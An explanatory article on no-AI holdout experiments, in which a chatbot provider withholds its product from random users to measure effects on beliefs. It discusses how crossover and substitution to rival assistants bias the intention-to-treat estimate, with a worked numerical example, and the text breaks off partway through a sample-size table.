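# Noncompliance and substitution in no-AI holdout experiments

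## What a no-AI holdout is and what it is meant to show

A no-AI holdout is an experiment in which the company behind a chatbot withholds it from a randomly chosen group of users for a limited time, then compares their beliefs with those of users who kept it. The aim is to learn whether using AI changes what people think about, say, a tax or a vaccine. Technology companies already use holdouts to measure the effects of their products. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* defines the group as users whom a company permanently excludes from one or more features to measure the cumulative effect over time. A chatbot holdout would more plausibly last weeks or months.

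The term "no-AI" describes the comparison the experimenter wants, but the experiment may not provide it. The company controls little beyond access to its own chatbot. Someone who loses that access can open another assistant in the same browser, or read an AI-written summary at the top of their search results without asking for it.

### The procedure

Facebook's advertising holdout is a well-documented model. Since 2013 the company has kept ads out of the newsfeeds of a random 0.5% of its users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues describe the assignment method in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025). When a person joins, Facebook's software turns the new user ID into an effectively random value (a "hash") that determines whether the person goes into the group with ads or the group without. The assignment lasts as long as the person stays on Facebook. In spring 2022 the researchers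 asked 53,083 people from both groups how much money they would want in return for giving up Facebook for a month. The median was $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them, a statistically insignificant difference.

A chatbot provider would follow the same steps. It first decides which accounts are eligible, for example those of adults who used the chatbot in the past month, and randomly splits them into two groups. One group loses access to the chatbot for, say, eight weeks, while the other keeps it. The provider then asks both groups the same questions about their beliefs and compares the average answers. Ideally, it also asks these questions before the experiment starts. The provider can withhold the whole chatbot or a single AI feature, such as a writing assistant in an email program.

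People locked out of a chatbot are hard to survey because they have no reason to visit it. The provider has to reach them some other way, probably by email, whereas Facebook could place its invitation at the top of the newsfeed because people without ads still visited Facebook. Even on Facebook, few people answered. The company sent invitations to 9.6 million users, of whom 1.2 million saw one. The response rate was 3.1% in the group without ads and 2.4% in the group with them. A gap like that matters if the people who answer in one group differ in kind from those who answer in the other, because the survey then loses some of the comparability that random assignment created. Taking away an entire product seems likely to widen the gap.

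Outsiders can seldom run such an experiment. Nils Wernerfelt, one of the Facebook researchers, told Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, that an academic needs Meta's infrastructure and data to answer a question like this one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that they measured what happens when one user stops seeing ads while everyone else continues to see them. A chatbot holdout has the same limit, which more data would not remove. The holdout user's friends, colleagues and newspapers go on using AI, so the experiment cannot show what a society without chatbots would believe.

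### Why small and gradual influence calls for a holdout

Much of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from sessions in which a person has one conversation with a model that is trying to change their mind. Models are very persuasive in these sessions. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli reviews the research and cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which AI systems moved people's views about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. Yet he finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside the studies. The sessions measure how much a model can sway someone who has sat down to argue with it. People ordinarily use AI mostly for recipes, homework and emails, with an occasional political question, and any influence this has on them may build up over months.

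Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the same followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The quiet argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out people's answers are), or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

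A shift of 0.034 standard deviations is too small to detect by reading transcripts or asking users whether they had changed their minds. It shows up only as a difference between the averages of large groups. By the standard sample-size formula, a plain comparison of two equal groups needs about 13,600 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Measuring beliefs beforehand lowers that number, but a provider with millions of accounts can still reach it far more easily than a university laboratory can.

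Long holdouts can also reveal effects that short tests miss. Spotify reports that its holdouts have found cases where features that each looked beneficial in a short test had a negative combined effect over months. A chatbot could have a similar cumulative effect if it slightly favoured one framing of an issue across thousands of unrelated answers, even if nobody would see any single answer as persuasion.

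All three groups in the eight-week experiment had a chatbot, however, so the researchers could compare ways for a chatbot to behave but could not measure how having one at all affects a person's views. A holdout is supposed to add that comparison. Comparing users with people who have never used a chatbot is no longer easy. Nautilus notes that such people would be difficult to find, and quotes Gilbert, a researcher who studies how people hand mental work to external aids, as calling it "unethical" to deny people a technology in a long-term trial. A provider that withholds only its own product for a few weeks asks much less of its users because they can switch to another chatbot, but such switching also spoils the comparison.

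### Potential outcomes and the three states of use

Statisticians define what a holdout compares in terms of *potential outcomes*, the results that the same person would have under different conditions. Only one of these outcomes ever happens. In discussing the value of finishing high school, *Answering Causal Questions Using Observational Data* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2021) explains that a person takes one path, and that to find its effect we must compare it with a "counterfactual" path the person did not take.

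The notation for a chatbot holdout has three parts.

- **Assignment, Z.** This is what the provider's random draw decides. Z = 1 means that the provider offers the person the chatbot, and Z = 0 that it withholds it.
- **State of use.** This is what the person actually does during the study. In state N the person uses no AI and sees no AI output. In state A the person uses the chatbot under study, whether or not other AI tools as well. In state B the person uses or sees other AI but not that chatbot.
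- **Outcome, Y.** This is the belief that the survey measures, such as agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Y(N), Y(A) and Y(B) are the answers the same person would give at the end of the study after spending it in each state.

For any one person, "the effect of the chatbot" could mean Y(A) − Y(N), the effect of using it compared with using no AI, or Y(A) − Y(B), the effect of using it compared with using some other AI. The two can differ a lot. If two rival assistants give nearly the same answers about a carbon tax, Y(A) − Y(B) will be near zero even if both strongly shape the user's opinion. Ben Tappin points out more generally in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that even the sign of a chatbot's effect can depend on the comparison.

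State N includes whatever people do instead of using AI. Tappin describes two experiments on beliefs about US crime rates and vaccine safety, in which people explored the topics with ChatGPT, searched the internet or did neither. Both ChatGPT and searching left people better informed than doing neither, and the researchers could not distinguish between the effects of the two. An estimate of Y(A) − Y(N) therefore depends on what people in state N would use instead of AI, and a study must allow them their usual non-AI sources to describe ordinary life.

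State B is also broad. It ranges from using a rival assistant for hours a day to merely coming across AI text. Even that incidental exposure could affect an experiment on beliefs. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search pages on publicly debated topics. AI summaries shifted attitudes more when they were at the top of the page than when they were in the middle.

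Keeping people in state N therefore takes deliberate work. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a laboratory study, blocked the major AI sites for its control group, switched off the AI components of Google search and told participants not to look for AI tools through the search engine. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blocked more than thirty assistants for people who had agreed to give up AI. A provider that only closes its own chatbot to some accounts does not block other AI tools or ask people to avoid them.

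### Noncompliance and its forms

*Noncompliance* is any difference between the condition a person was assigned and what they did. The term doesn't imply blame, since a withheld user who opens a competitor's app has usually broken no promise and may not know about the experiment. The table lists the combinations of assignment and behavior for a holdout intended as a comparison with no AI.

| Assignment | What the person does | State | Name |
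|---|---|---|---|
| Offered (Z = 1) | Uses the chatbot | A | Compliance |
| Offered (Z = 1) | Never opens it, and uses no AI or only other AI | N or B | Not using what is offered |
| Withheld (Z = 0) | Uses no AI and sees none | N | Compliance |
| Withheld (Z = 0) | Reaches the same chatbot by another route | A | Crossover |
| Withheld (Z = 0) | Turns to another AI tool instead | B | Substitution |

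*Not using what is offered* happens even at work, with tools that should save time. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, reviews a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 238 physicians either received one of two AI "scribes", which draft notes from conversations with patients, or worked as usual. About 15% of the physicians with a scribe never used it, and the group as a whole used the tools in only 30–34% of visits.

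*Crossover* occurs when a user assigned to go without a chatbot uses that chatbot anyway, for instance by signing up with a second email address or borrowing a partner's phone. Facebook's researchers had the same problem when they paid some users to deactivate their accounts for a month. Meta could check that the old accounts stayed deactivated, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not prevent anyone from opening a new one.

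*Substitution* occurs when a withheld user turns to a different AI tool for what the withheld chatbot would have done. For example, a student is substituting if they find one assistant unavailable and paste the same essay question into another. Someone who sees the same search summaries whether or not the chatbot is available is also in state B when the provider withholds the chatbot, but they are not substituting, because the withholding didn't change their exposure to the summaries.

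*Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments* (Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues, 2000) describes this problem in an experimental evaluation of classroom training. People randomly excluded from the programme could find good substitutes for it, and some of those admitted dropped out for better alternatives. The paper warns that such results are often misread, because a programme that does no better than its close substitutes may still provide a kind of service that works. Likewise, if people in a chatbot holdout can easily use other assistants, a small difference in beliefs is weak evidence that AI has little influence.

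Researchers who run trials of AI often group crossover and substitution together as "contamination". For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts with experience of such trials. The paper uses "contamination" for any case in which control group members get direct access to the restricted tools or comparable ones, and "spillover" for indirect exposure, as when a classmate passes on what a chatbot wrote. In a holdout, it is useful to distinguish crossover from substitution because crossover puts a person in state A and substitution puts a person in state B.

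One interviewee, identified as Expert A, expects cheating to be a much bigger problem in trials of language models than in drug trials, especially when the control group has internet access. Expert A said of patients who are not given the drug that "they're probably not going to be able to acquire it." Prescription requirements and limited supply make the drug hard to get, and a placebo can keep patients from knowing that they didn't receive it. A user who loses access to a chatbot notices at once and can replace it in a minute, often for free. The interviewees suggested remedies such as monitoring and restricted laptops, but these suit a study with willing participants better than an unannounced change to a few hundred thousand accounts.

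As Tappin notes, drug trials may compare a new drug with the existing standard of care rather than with nothing, since that is what patients would otherwise receive. The researchers choose that comparison and write it into the protocol. In a holdout, however, each user denied the AI chooses what to do instead, and the provider may never learn what they chose.

### What randomisation secures, and the quantities it leads to

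Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, at the time of the draw. Each has about the same proportion of political enthusiasts, heavy AI users and people who distrust technology, and the groups are also similar in traits that nobody has measured. A later difference between the full groups therefore counts as an effect of the assignment. But the draw determines only Z. The withheld users choose what to do next, and their choices reflect the same traits that the draw balanced.

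Excluding the withheld users who opened another assistant makes the two groups less comparable. The withheld users who remain are those who went without AI when they could have used it. They may be less curious, busier or more suspicious of machines than the average user, and their political views may differ for those reasons alone. The offered group still includes people who would have switched to another assistant if theirs had been withheld.

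It is safer to start from the *estimand*, the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate. It specifies whose outcome is measured, under which two conditions, and over what period. One example is "the average difference in support for a carbon tax among adult users, between eight weeks with this chatbot and eight weeks with no AI." Replacing "no AI" with "whatever they would use if this chatbot were unavailable" gives a different estimand, which may have a different value.

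The *intention-to-treat effect*, or ITT, is the difference in average outcome between the groups people were assigned to, whatever they then did. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, it is the norm in medical research, where full compliance is the exception outside certain clinical trials. The ITT keeps the random groups intact, but it does not measure the effect of following the treatment. The Academy cites a warning that it can make an unsafe intervention look safe.

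A *complier* is a person whose assignment changes their use of the treatment, as the study defines it. The *complier average causal effect* (CACE), which economists call the local average treatment effect (LATE), is the average effect of the treatment on compliers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2021) gives the example of offering people a computing course. Some people would take the course without the offer, and others would not take it even if offered. The compliers are those who take it because of the offer, and the researcher cannot tell which individuals they are. With a chatbot, who counts as a complier also depends on how the study defines the treatment. A user who switches to a rival when the provider withholds its product is a complier if the treatment is that chatbot, but not if the treatment is AI of any kind.

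## Where users go when one chatbot is withheld

People who lose access to one chatbot can switch to an assistant they did not use before or continue with another they already used. They can also encounter embedded AI, meaning AI output built into products that people use for other reasons, such as summaries above search results or suggested replies in an email program. They also read text that other people wrote with AI, often without knowing it.

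### Which contact with AI the withholding causes

Some people in the withheld group use another chatbot only because the provider has closed the first one. Suppose a woman opens Claude for the first time on the day she loses ChatGPT, and would not have opened it if she had been assigned to the offered group. Her switch makes the two groups differ less in their use of AI than the experimenter intended.

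Other contact with AI, such as reading Google's AI summaries every morning, would have happened in either group. It creates no difference between the groups, but it means the experiment measures what a chatbot adds for people who already get AI answers elsewhere. That could be less than it would add for people who get none.

A participant's use of another chatbot can be partly an existing habit and partly substitution. Someone who used Gemini for travel plans and ChatGPT for everything else may take everything to Gemini once ChatGPT is withheld, and only the extra use is an effect of the withholding. The same applies to search. A participant who makes ten more Google searches a week on a desktop computer after losing the chatbot would see about three more AI summaries, at the March 2026 rate given below.

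| Contact with AI | In the offered group | In the withheld group |
|---|---|---|
| A newly adopted assistant | Only people who would have tried it anyway | The same people, plus those who adopt it as a replacement |
| An assistant already in use | Usual use | Usual use, plus tasks moved over from the missing chatbot |
| Embedded AI | Usual exposure | Usual exposure, plus summaries seen in extra searches |
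| Text that others wrote with AI | Usual exposure | Nearly the same, plus help from people who use AI |

Among people who would use the chatbot if offered it, the *substitution share* is the fraction who use another AI tool when the provider withholds it. This includes people who are new to Claude and people who have long used Gemini. It excludes people whose only contact with AI is through a search summary or a colleague's email, although they are also in state B.

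### How many people already use several assistants

ChatGPT's share of worldwide traffic to generative AI websites fell from 76.4% in mid-2025 to 52.7% in May 2026, according to figures from the web-analytics firm Similarweb reported by PPC Land (2026). Of the chatbots Similarweb tracked, Claude gained the most share in the final month of that period.

Market shares do not show how many people use more than one assistant. ChatGPT's share would fall if its users left for Gemini, if they kept ChatGPT and added Gemini, or if newcomers to AI started with Gemini. Only the people who added Gemini would have a second assistant to use when ChatGPT was withheld.

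Surveys come closer to showing where users go when one chatbot is withheld. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed US adults in February 2026, and EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports the results by product. Chatbots are used by 49% of adults, and 44% have used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft Copilot and 14% Meta AI. The shares for the four products add up to 99%, about twice the share who use chatbots, so the average chatbot user has tried about two of them.

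At most 5% of adults use chatbots but have never used ChatGPT. Even if all of them use Gemini, the same figures imply that at least 19% of adults, or about four in ten chatbot users, have used both Gemini and ChatGPT. The share who have used two or more assistants is probably higher, though people who have tried an assistant may not use it regularly.

Direct counts of how many assistants people use come from smaller groups. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that the 170 active users who gave complete answers had used an average of 2.83 platforms each in the previous six months, and only 17.6% had used just one. In a survey for *LLMartini* (2025), a tool for querying several models at once, 93% of users reported using two or more concurrently. Most of those surveyed used AI more than five times a day, so they were heavier users than a typical holdout would include. These figures suggest that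 a large share of people denied one chatbot would already know another, but they do not show how many would use it for the same work.

People also combine assistants within a single task. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a diary study of people who use several models, describes users doing this to draw on the models' different strengths. Someone who drafts with one assistant and checks the draft with another might simply ask the second to do both if they lost access to the first.

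### AI that people meet without looking for it

Google's AI Overviews are AI-generated summaries shown above the ordinary search results. They appeared on 23.4% of US desktop Google searches in April 2025 and on 33.6% in March 2026, according to Comscore, an audience-measurement company. Microsoft's Bing showed its equivalent on 16.7% of searches in March 2026, up from 10.9% a year earlier.

In Pew Research Center's February survey, 60% of US adults said they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not, and 10% were not sure. The share who read them was highest, at 72%, among people aged 18 to 29 and lowest among those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*). The question asked only whether people ever read the summaries, so it doesn't measure how often they do. The 10% who were not sure are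 a reason for caution about relying on people's own reports of using embedded AI.

Having a chatbot does not seem to stop people from searching. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used household browsing records from when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to all its users. It compared 945 households that had previously used ChatGPT without logging in with 429 that had used Gemini but never ChatGPT. ChatGPT sessions rose in the first group, with no detectable fall in searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo. Both groups in a holdout would therefore probably keep seeing search summaries. However, the households in this study gained an AI feature, and people who lose a whole chatbot may well search more.

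Figures for phones, messaging and office software are harder to find. Meta has built its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft has built Copilot into Word and Outlook, so some of the people who told Pew they had used Meta AI or Copilot may have come across it while using those apps for something else. All these features stay switched on when a provider withholds a separate chatbot.

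Exposure to text that others wrote with AI is even harder to measure. A newspaper article, a product review or a message from a friend may contain sentences from a chatbot, and the reader usually can't tell. There seems to be no good estimate of how much of an ordinary person's reading comes from AI. This exposure should be almost equal in the two groups, because a holdout of a few hundred thousand accounts barely changes what everyone else writes.

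### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT on Friday 31 March 2023, citing privacy concerns, and OpenAI closed access for users in Italy until 28 April. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) examined whether people got around the ban. They looked at searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and at use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They used trends in other EU countries to estimate what both would have been in Italy without the ban.

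On the first working day after Italy lost access to ChatGPT, Google's index of search interest in VPNs was 52.2 points higher than expected. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points over the working week. About 9.4% more people than expected used Tor "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, that week, while use of ordinary Tor connections hardly changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret this pattern as Italians finding a way back to ChatGPT, which is plausible, but the data do not measure how many ChatGPT users regained access.

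Getting around the block in a holdout would be crossover, and it might be easier than it was during Italy's ban. If the provider closes individual accounts rather than blocking a whole country, users can open a new account with a second email address. But the Italian ban was national news, and Italians shared guides online to circumventing it, while people in an unannounced holdout may not know that anyone else has lost access.

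Evidence on whether Italians moved to other AI tools is less direct, and comes from programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub. If programmers had switched to an equally good tool, their output should not have changed. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early version of the research, reported that the chance of releasing software fell by about half for two business days among users who listed an employer or other organisation. The 2024 version, which replaced it, covers more than 36,000 users in Italy and three other countries and finds no significant overall change in output over the first four working days. That could mean that programmers found substitutes, or that ChatGPT contributed little to their work at the time.

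*Beyond Code* (2025) compared GitHub users in Italy with those in France and Portugal over all four weeks of the ban and found output 6.4% lower in Italy. It also tested three ways users might have avoided the ban's effects.

*Beyond Code* ruled out a move to another general chatbot while ChatGPT was blocked in Italy. It says none was available, since Google's Bard reached the EU in July 2023 and Anthropic's Claude reached Europe in May 2024. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard were still accessible. *Beyond Code* is more convincing about the official launches because it gives dates, but people who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT could also have used it to reach a chatbot not yet offered in Italy.

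*Beyond Code* tested whether programmers switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant that the ban did not affect, by comparing projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. If programmers had switched, output should have fallen less in the supported languages. It fell by 5.2% in those languages and 8.5% in the others. *Beyond Code* treats these declines as similar and finds no evidence of substantial switching. The estimates are too imprecise to tell apart, but switching would produce a difference in this direction, so the test does not rule out a modest amount of it.

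The check on VPNs is weaker. *Beyond Code* repeated its analysis on only the first week of the ban, on the assumption that few people had a VPN by then, and got similar results. But search data from Kreitmeir and Raschky show that interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day of the ban.

The Italian case therefore offers good evidence of attempted crossover but little evidence about substitution, because ChatGPT had few rivals in April 2023. A user who loses ChatGPT today can open Gemini or Claude without a VPN, so switching to a rival should be far more common now.

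### Outages

Chatbots also become unavailable by accident. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 AI service incidents in 2025 and 2026, including 709 disruptions lasting between one hour and one day at 17 companies that make AI models. He looked at traders who write automated programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when each account releases a new program. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing a program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was still at 66% two days later, then rebounded on the third day. Programs already running kept trading as before.

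A drop of a third means that many of these traders did not replace the missing AI service quickly enough to keep working at their normal pace. The rebound suggests that some waited and caught up. But as Wu notes, the blockchain does not record which AI service a trader uses or whether the trader switched during the disruption, so it cannot be used to calculate the share who switched. Wu also cites a finding that customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when it went down, so some people may manage for a while without a replacement.

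Press reports describe users moving to rivals. During one ChatGPT outage, searches for Claude nearly doubled and DeepSeek's traffic rose by 109%, according to IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam*. These figures are second-hand, and the rivals started from a small base. TechRadar's *Google Gemini just saw a 46% spike in traffic* cites Similarweb data in which ChatGPT had 78% of chatbot traffic and DeepSeek had 4%. At those shares, a 109% rise at DeepSeek would equal less than 6% of ChatGPT's usual traffic. Some of the added traffic may also have come from existing DeepSeek users or people curious about the news.

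### What people do when they lose a social media app

Experiments on social media have tracked people's time more closely. *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2025) used software on participants' Android phones to block either Instagram or YouTube and record how they spent their time instead. Participants moved to several kinds of app, not just close equivalents, and spent substantially more time away from screens.

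In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day for the average participant. Participants also spent less time on other social media, and more time watching television and seeing friends and family.

On 4 October 2021, an accidental outage took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide for about six hours. Tracking software recorded what roughly 14,000 people in the United States and Spain did on their devices. For every minute Americans lost on the three apps, they spent 0.07 minutes more on other social media and 0.06 more on messaging apps. In Spain the figures were 0.11 and 0.12. In the United States, total time on devices fell by more than the time lost on the three apps, perhaps because the apps' notifications had been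 prompting people to pick up their phones.

These rates are based on minutes, whereas the substitution share is based on people, so someone who spends an hour less on a chatbot and five minutes more on a rival still counts fully towards the share. The comparison with chatbots also has limits. A rival social network is of little use to someone whose friends are not on it, but a rival chatbot works just as well however few people use it. People also often open a chatbot because they have something to finish. Both differences suggest that people replace a chatbot more readily than they replace Instagram, but nobody has measured the two side by side.

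### Why the substitution share varies

Whether people substitute probably depends most on whether they already know an alternative. During the 2021 outage, Americans who had used other social media in the previous four weeks spent 0.078 more minutes on them for each minute they lost, compared with 0.005 for those who had not. If chatbot users behave the same way, substitution in a holdout will be much higher among people who already have a second assistant. Age may also matter, since Americans under 35 moved more of their time to other social media than older people did.

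Where users go also depends on the task. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to give up chatbots and similar AI tools for four working days, and analysed the diaries and interviews of ten who kept to the rules. The researchers offered anyone who found abstaining difficult software to block the tools, including Google's AI features. Participants went back to ordinary web searches and found them laborious. Some sought help from other people, who were free to ask a chatbot. Others postponed tasks, gave up or accepted rougher work, like the student who stopped polishing her English emails to her professor.

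Because the participants had agreed to avoid all such tools, these choices show what people do when switching is not allowed. One participant told Oh and colleagues that she would normally rather switch from ChatGPT to Grok, another chatbot, than consult a person. In a holdout, someone with an essay due tomorrow has a strong reason to switch chatbots too, while someone with an idle question about a carbon tax may not ask it at all. For a study of beliefs, substitution matters most when users take questions that could affect those beliefs to another assistant. A user who moves all their coding to another assistant may never discuss politics with it.

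People may turn to substitutes more as a holdout goes on. They can wait out an hour's outage or postpone a task for four days, as one of Oh and colleagues' participants did, but few can put off their work for eight weeks. Even within the six-hour outage of 2021, substitution grew. For each minute lost, Americans spent an extra 0.013 minutes on other social media in the first half and 0.118 in the second. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and found that use of a new model jumped on release and levelled off within a few weeks. Ordinary users may switch more slowly than developers, who choose models as part of their work. Still, a substitution share measured in the first days of a holdout is likely to be too low for the whole period, unless many people lose interest in AI once their usual chatbot has gone. Telling users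 when access will return could also lower the share, by giving them a reason to wait.

No published study appears to have withheld a single chatbot from a random group and recorded which other assistants people then used. The 2026 deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues blocked more than thirty assistants together, so it could not show which of them people would have switched to. A provider's logs do not record visits to its rivals. The existing evidence makes a substitution share near zero implausible for regular users over several weeks, but it does not establish whether the share is closer to 30% or 80%.

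## What the intention-to-treat effect measures when the withheld group uses other AI

The provider can calculate the intention-to-treat effect (ITT) of a holdout from the two groups' average answers alone, without knowing who switched to another assistant. But the result depends on how many people switched and on how the other assistants affected those people's beliefs.

### The decomposition

D(1) is a person's AI use if the provider offers them the chatbot, and D(0) is their AI use if the provider withholds it. Each can be N (no AI), A (the chatbot) or B (only other AI). The person's survey answer is Y(D(1)) in the offered group and Y(D(0)) in the withheld group. Because the provider assigns people at random, the difference between the two group averages estimates the ITT, which is the average of Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0)) across all eligible users.

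Three possible states under each assignment make nine combinations. Suppose that there is no crossover, so nobody reaches the chatbot when the provider withholds it. That rules out three of the nine. Suppose also that anyone whose state depends on the assignment uses the chatbot when offered it. That rules out the person who would use no AI in one group and only Gemini in the other, and the person who would do the reverse. Four combinations remain:

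- people who use the chatbot if offered it and no AI if not (A→N)
- people who use the chatbot if offered it and other AI if not (A→B)
- people who use no AI either way
- people who use only other AI either way

Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, make the same assumption about families who enter a lottery for preschool places. An offer of a place at one preschool makes that preschool more attractive and leaves the alternatives as they were, so a family that changes its plans because of the offer must be doing so to accept it. The argument applies well to chatbots, because someone who ignores ChatGPT when it is available has little reason to take up Gemini when ChatGPT is withheld.

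The derivation also needs the exclusion restriction, the assumption that assignment affects beliefs only through the AI people use. This assumption might fail in a survey about regulating AI companies, because people who have just lost their chatbot may be annoyed with the company that removed it. The derivation also requires that one user's assignment not affect another user's answers.

Averaging Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0)) over the four groups then gives:

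ITT = P(A→N) × average of [Y(A) − Y(N)] among the A→N group + P(A→B) × average of [Y(A) − Y(B)] among the A→B group

P(A→N) is the share of all eligible users who would stop using AI if they lost the chatbot. The average beside it is the chatbot's effect on those users compared with no AI, which the experimenter wanted to know. P(A→B) is the share who would switch to another AI tool, and for them the formula includes only the difference between the two tools.

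People whose AI use would be the same in either group add nothing to the ITT effect. A Gemini user who never opens the chatbot, for example, will finish the study with the same beliefs in either group. Gemini may have changed those beliefs a great deal, but it would have done so under both assignments, so comparing the groups cancels it out. These people still count in the group averages, so the more of them there are, the smaller the ITT effect.

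### A worked example

Suppose that of every 100 users offered chatbot A, 70 use it, 10 use only a rival, B, and 20 use no AI. When the provider withholds A, 28 of the 70 stop using AI and 42 switch to B, so the substitution share is 60%. A survey measures support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with using no AI, A raises a user's support by 5 points and B raises it by 4.

| Users per 100 | State if offered A | State if A is withheld | Effect of the assignment on each | Contribution to the ITT |
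|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | A | N | 5 points | 0.28 × 5 = 1.40 |
| 42 | A | B | 5 − 4 = 1 point | 0.42 × 1 = 0.42 |
| 10 | B | B | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | N | N | 0 | 0 |
| **100** | | | | **1.82** |

Comparing the group averages gives the same answer. If everyone's support would be 50 without AI, the offered group averages 53.9, because 70% of its members gain 5 points and 10% gain 4. The withheld group averages 52.08, because 52% of its members use B and gain 4 points. The holdout therefore measures a difference of 1.82 points, less than half of the 3.9 points by which AI raised support in the offered group.

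If the 42 switchers had used no AI instead, the ITT would have been 0.70 × 5 = 3.5, which is still below 5 because 30 of the 100 users never open A. The measured ITT of 1.82 is 3.18 points below the chatbot's 5-point effect on a user. The 30 people who never open the chatbot account for 1.5 points of that gap, and the 42 who replace it when it is withheld account for the other 1.68.

In practice, the 28 people who stop using assistants probably still see AI summaries when they search, which strictly puts them in state B. Suppose those summaries alone raise support by 1 point, and the 5-point effect of using A already includes the effect of the summaries. Losing A then lowers support among the 28 people by 4 points instead of 5, and the ITT falls to 0.28 × 4 + 0.42 × 1 = 1.54.

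### When substitution shrinks the effect and when it enlarges it

It is tempting to call an ITT of 1.82 "conservative", meaning that the chatbot's effect against no AI must be at least that large. Whether this is right depends on B. For someone who switches, Y(A) − Y(B) equals Y(A) − Y(N) minus Y(B) − Y(N). Putting this into the decomposition gives:

ITT = ITT if nobody substituted − P(A→B) × average of [Y(B) − Y(N)] among the A→B group

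In the example, this is 3.5 − 0.42 × 4 = 1.82. How much substitution changes the ITT therefore depends on how many people switch and on the substitute's effect on them compared with no AI. The next table varies the effect of B and keeps the rest of the example fixed.

| Effect of B against no AI | Effect of A rather than B | ITT |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | −5 | −0.70 |
| +5 | 0 | 1.40 |
| +4 | +1 | 1.82 |
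| 0 | +5 | 3.50 |
| −4 | +9 | 5.18 |

If B has the same effect as A, the switchers add nothing to the ITT, and the 1.40 comes entirely from people who stopped using AI. If B lowers support by 4 points, the ITT is 5.18, which is larger than both the 3.5 that the provider would have found without substitution and A's effect on a single user. Part of that 5.18 is B's effect on the switchers. If B raises support twice as much as A does, the ITT is negative. A provider that read the ITT as its chatbot's effect would conclude that the chatbot lowers support for the policy, when it actually raises support.

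When the effects are the same for everyone, as here, the ITT both understates the chatbot's influence and keeps the right sign only if two conditions hold. B must push in the same direction as A, and the substitution share times B's effect must be smaller than A's effect. With a share of 60% and a 5-point effect of A, B's effect must be between 0 and about 8.3 points.

Those conditions probably hold for many factual questions, since assistants trained on much of the same text are likely to give similar answers. They are less likely to hold for contested political questions, because companies may train their models to respond to these differently. A single holdout that asks about several policies could understate the chatbot's influence on some and overstate it on others.

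Switchers may also choose different rivals. If half of the 42 went to an assistant that raises support by 4 points and half to one that lowers it by 4, their substitutes would have an average effect of zero and the ITT would be 3.5. A holdout without substitution would give the same ITT, even though here 42% of the withheld group switched and every switcher's views changed as a result.

People also differ in how easily a chatbot sways them. Heckman and Smith (1995), in *Assessing the Case for Social Experiments*, point out that the most favourable case for experiments ignores such differences and treats the average effect as the main quantity of interest. In a holdout, these differences affect the average itself, because the people who switch may be the heavy users whom AI influences most. Suppose A moves the 28 people who stop by only 2 points and the 42 who switch by 7, while B moves the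 switchers by 6. The average effect of A on its users is still 5 points, and the ITT without substitution is still 3.5. But the actual ITT is 0.28 × 2 + 0.42 × 1 = 0.98, and the withheld group now mainly shows A's effect on people it hardly influences.

In the limiting case, everyone who loses A switches to B and B has the same effect, so P(A→N) and Y(A) − Y(B) are both zero. The ITT is then zero whether each chatbot moves its users by 1 point or by 50.

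### The cost in sample size

When substitution shrinks the ITT, the effect also becomes harder to detect. The random error in a group average falls with the square root of the number of people in the group, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Detecting an effect of 1.82 points instead of 3.5 takes (3.5 ÷ 1.82)², or about 3.7, times as many people.

The table below applies the standard sample-size formula to the running example, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. It assumes answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and varies only the substitution share.

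| Substitution share | ITT | People needed in each group | Multiple of the sample without substitution |
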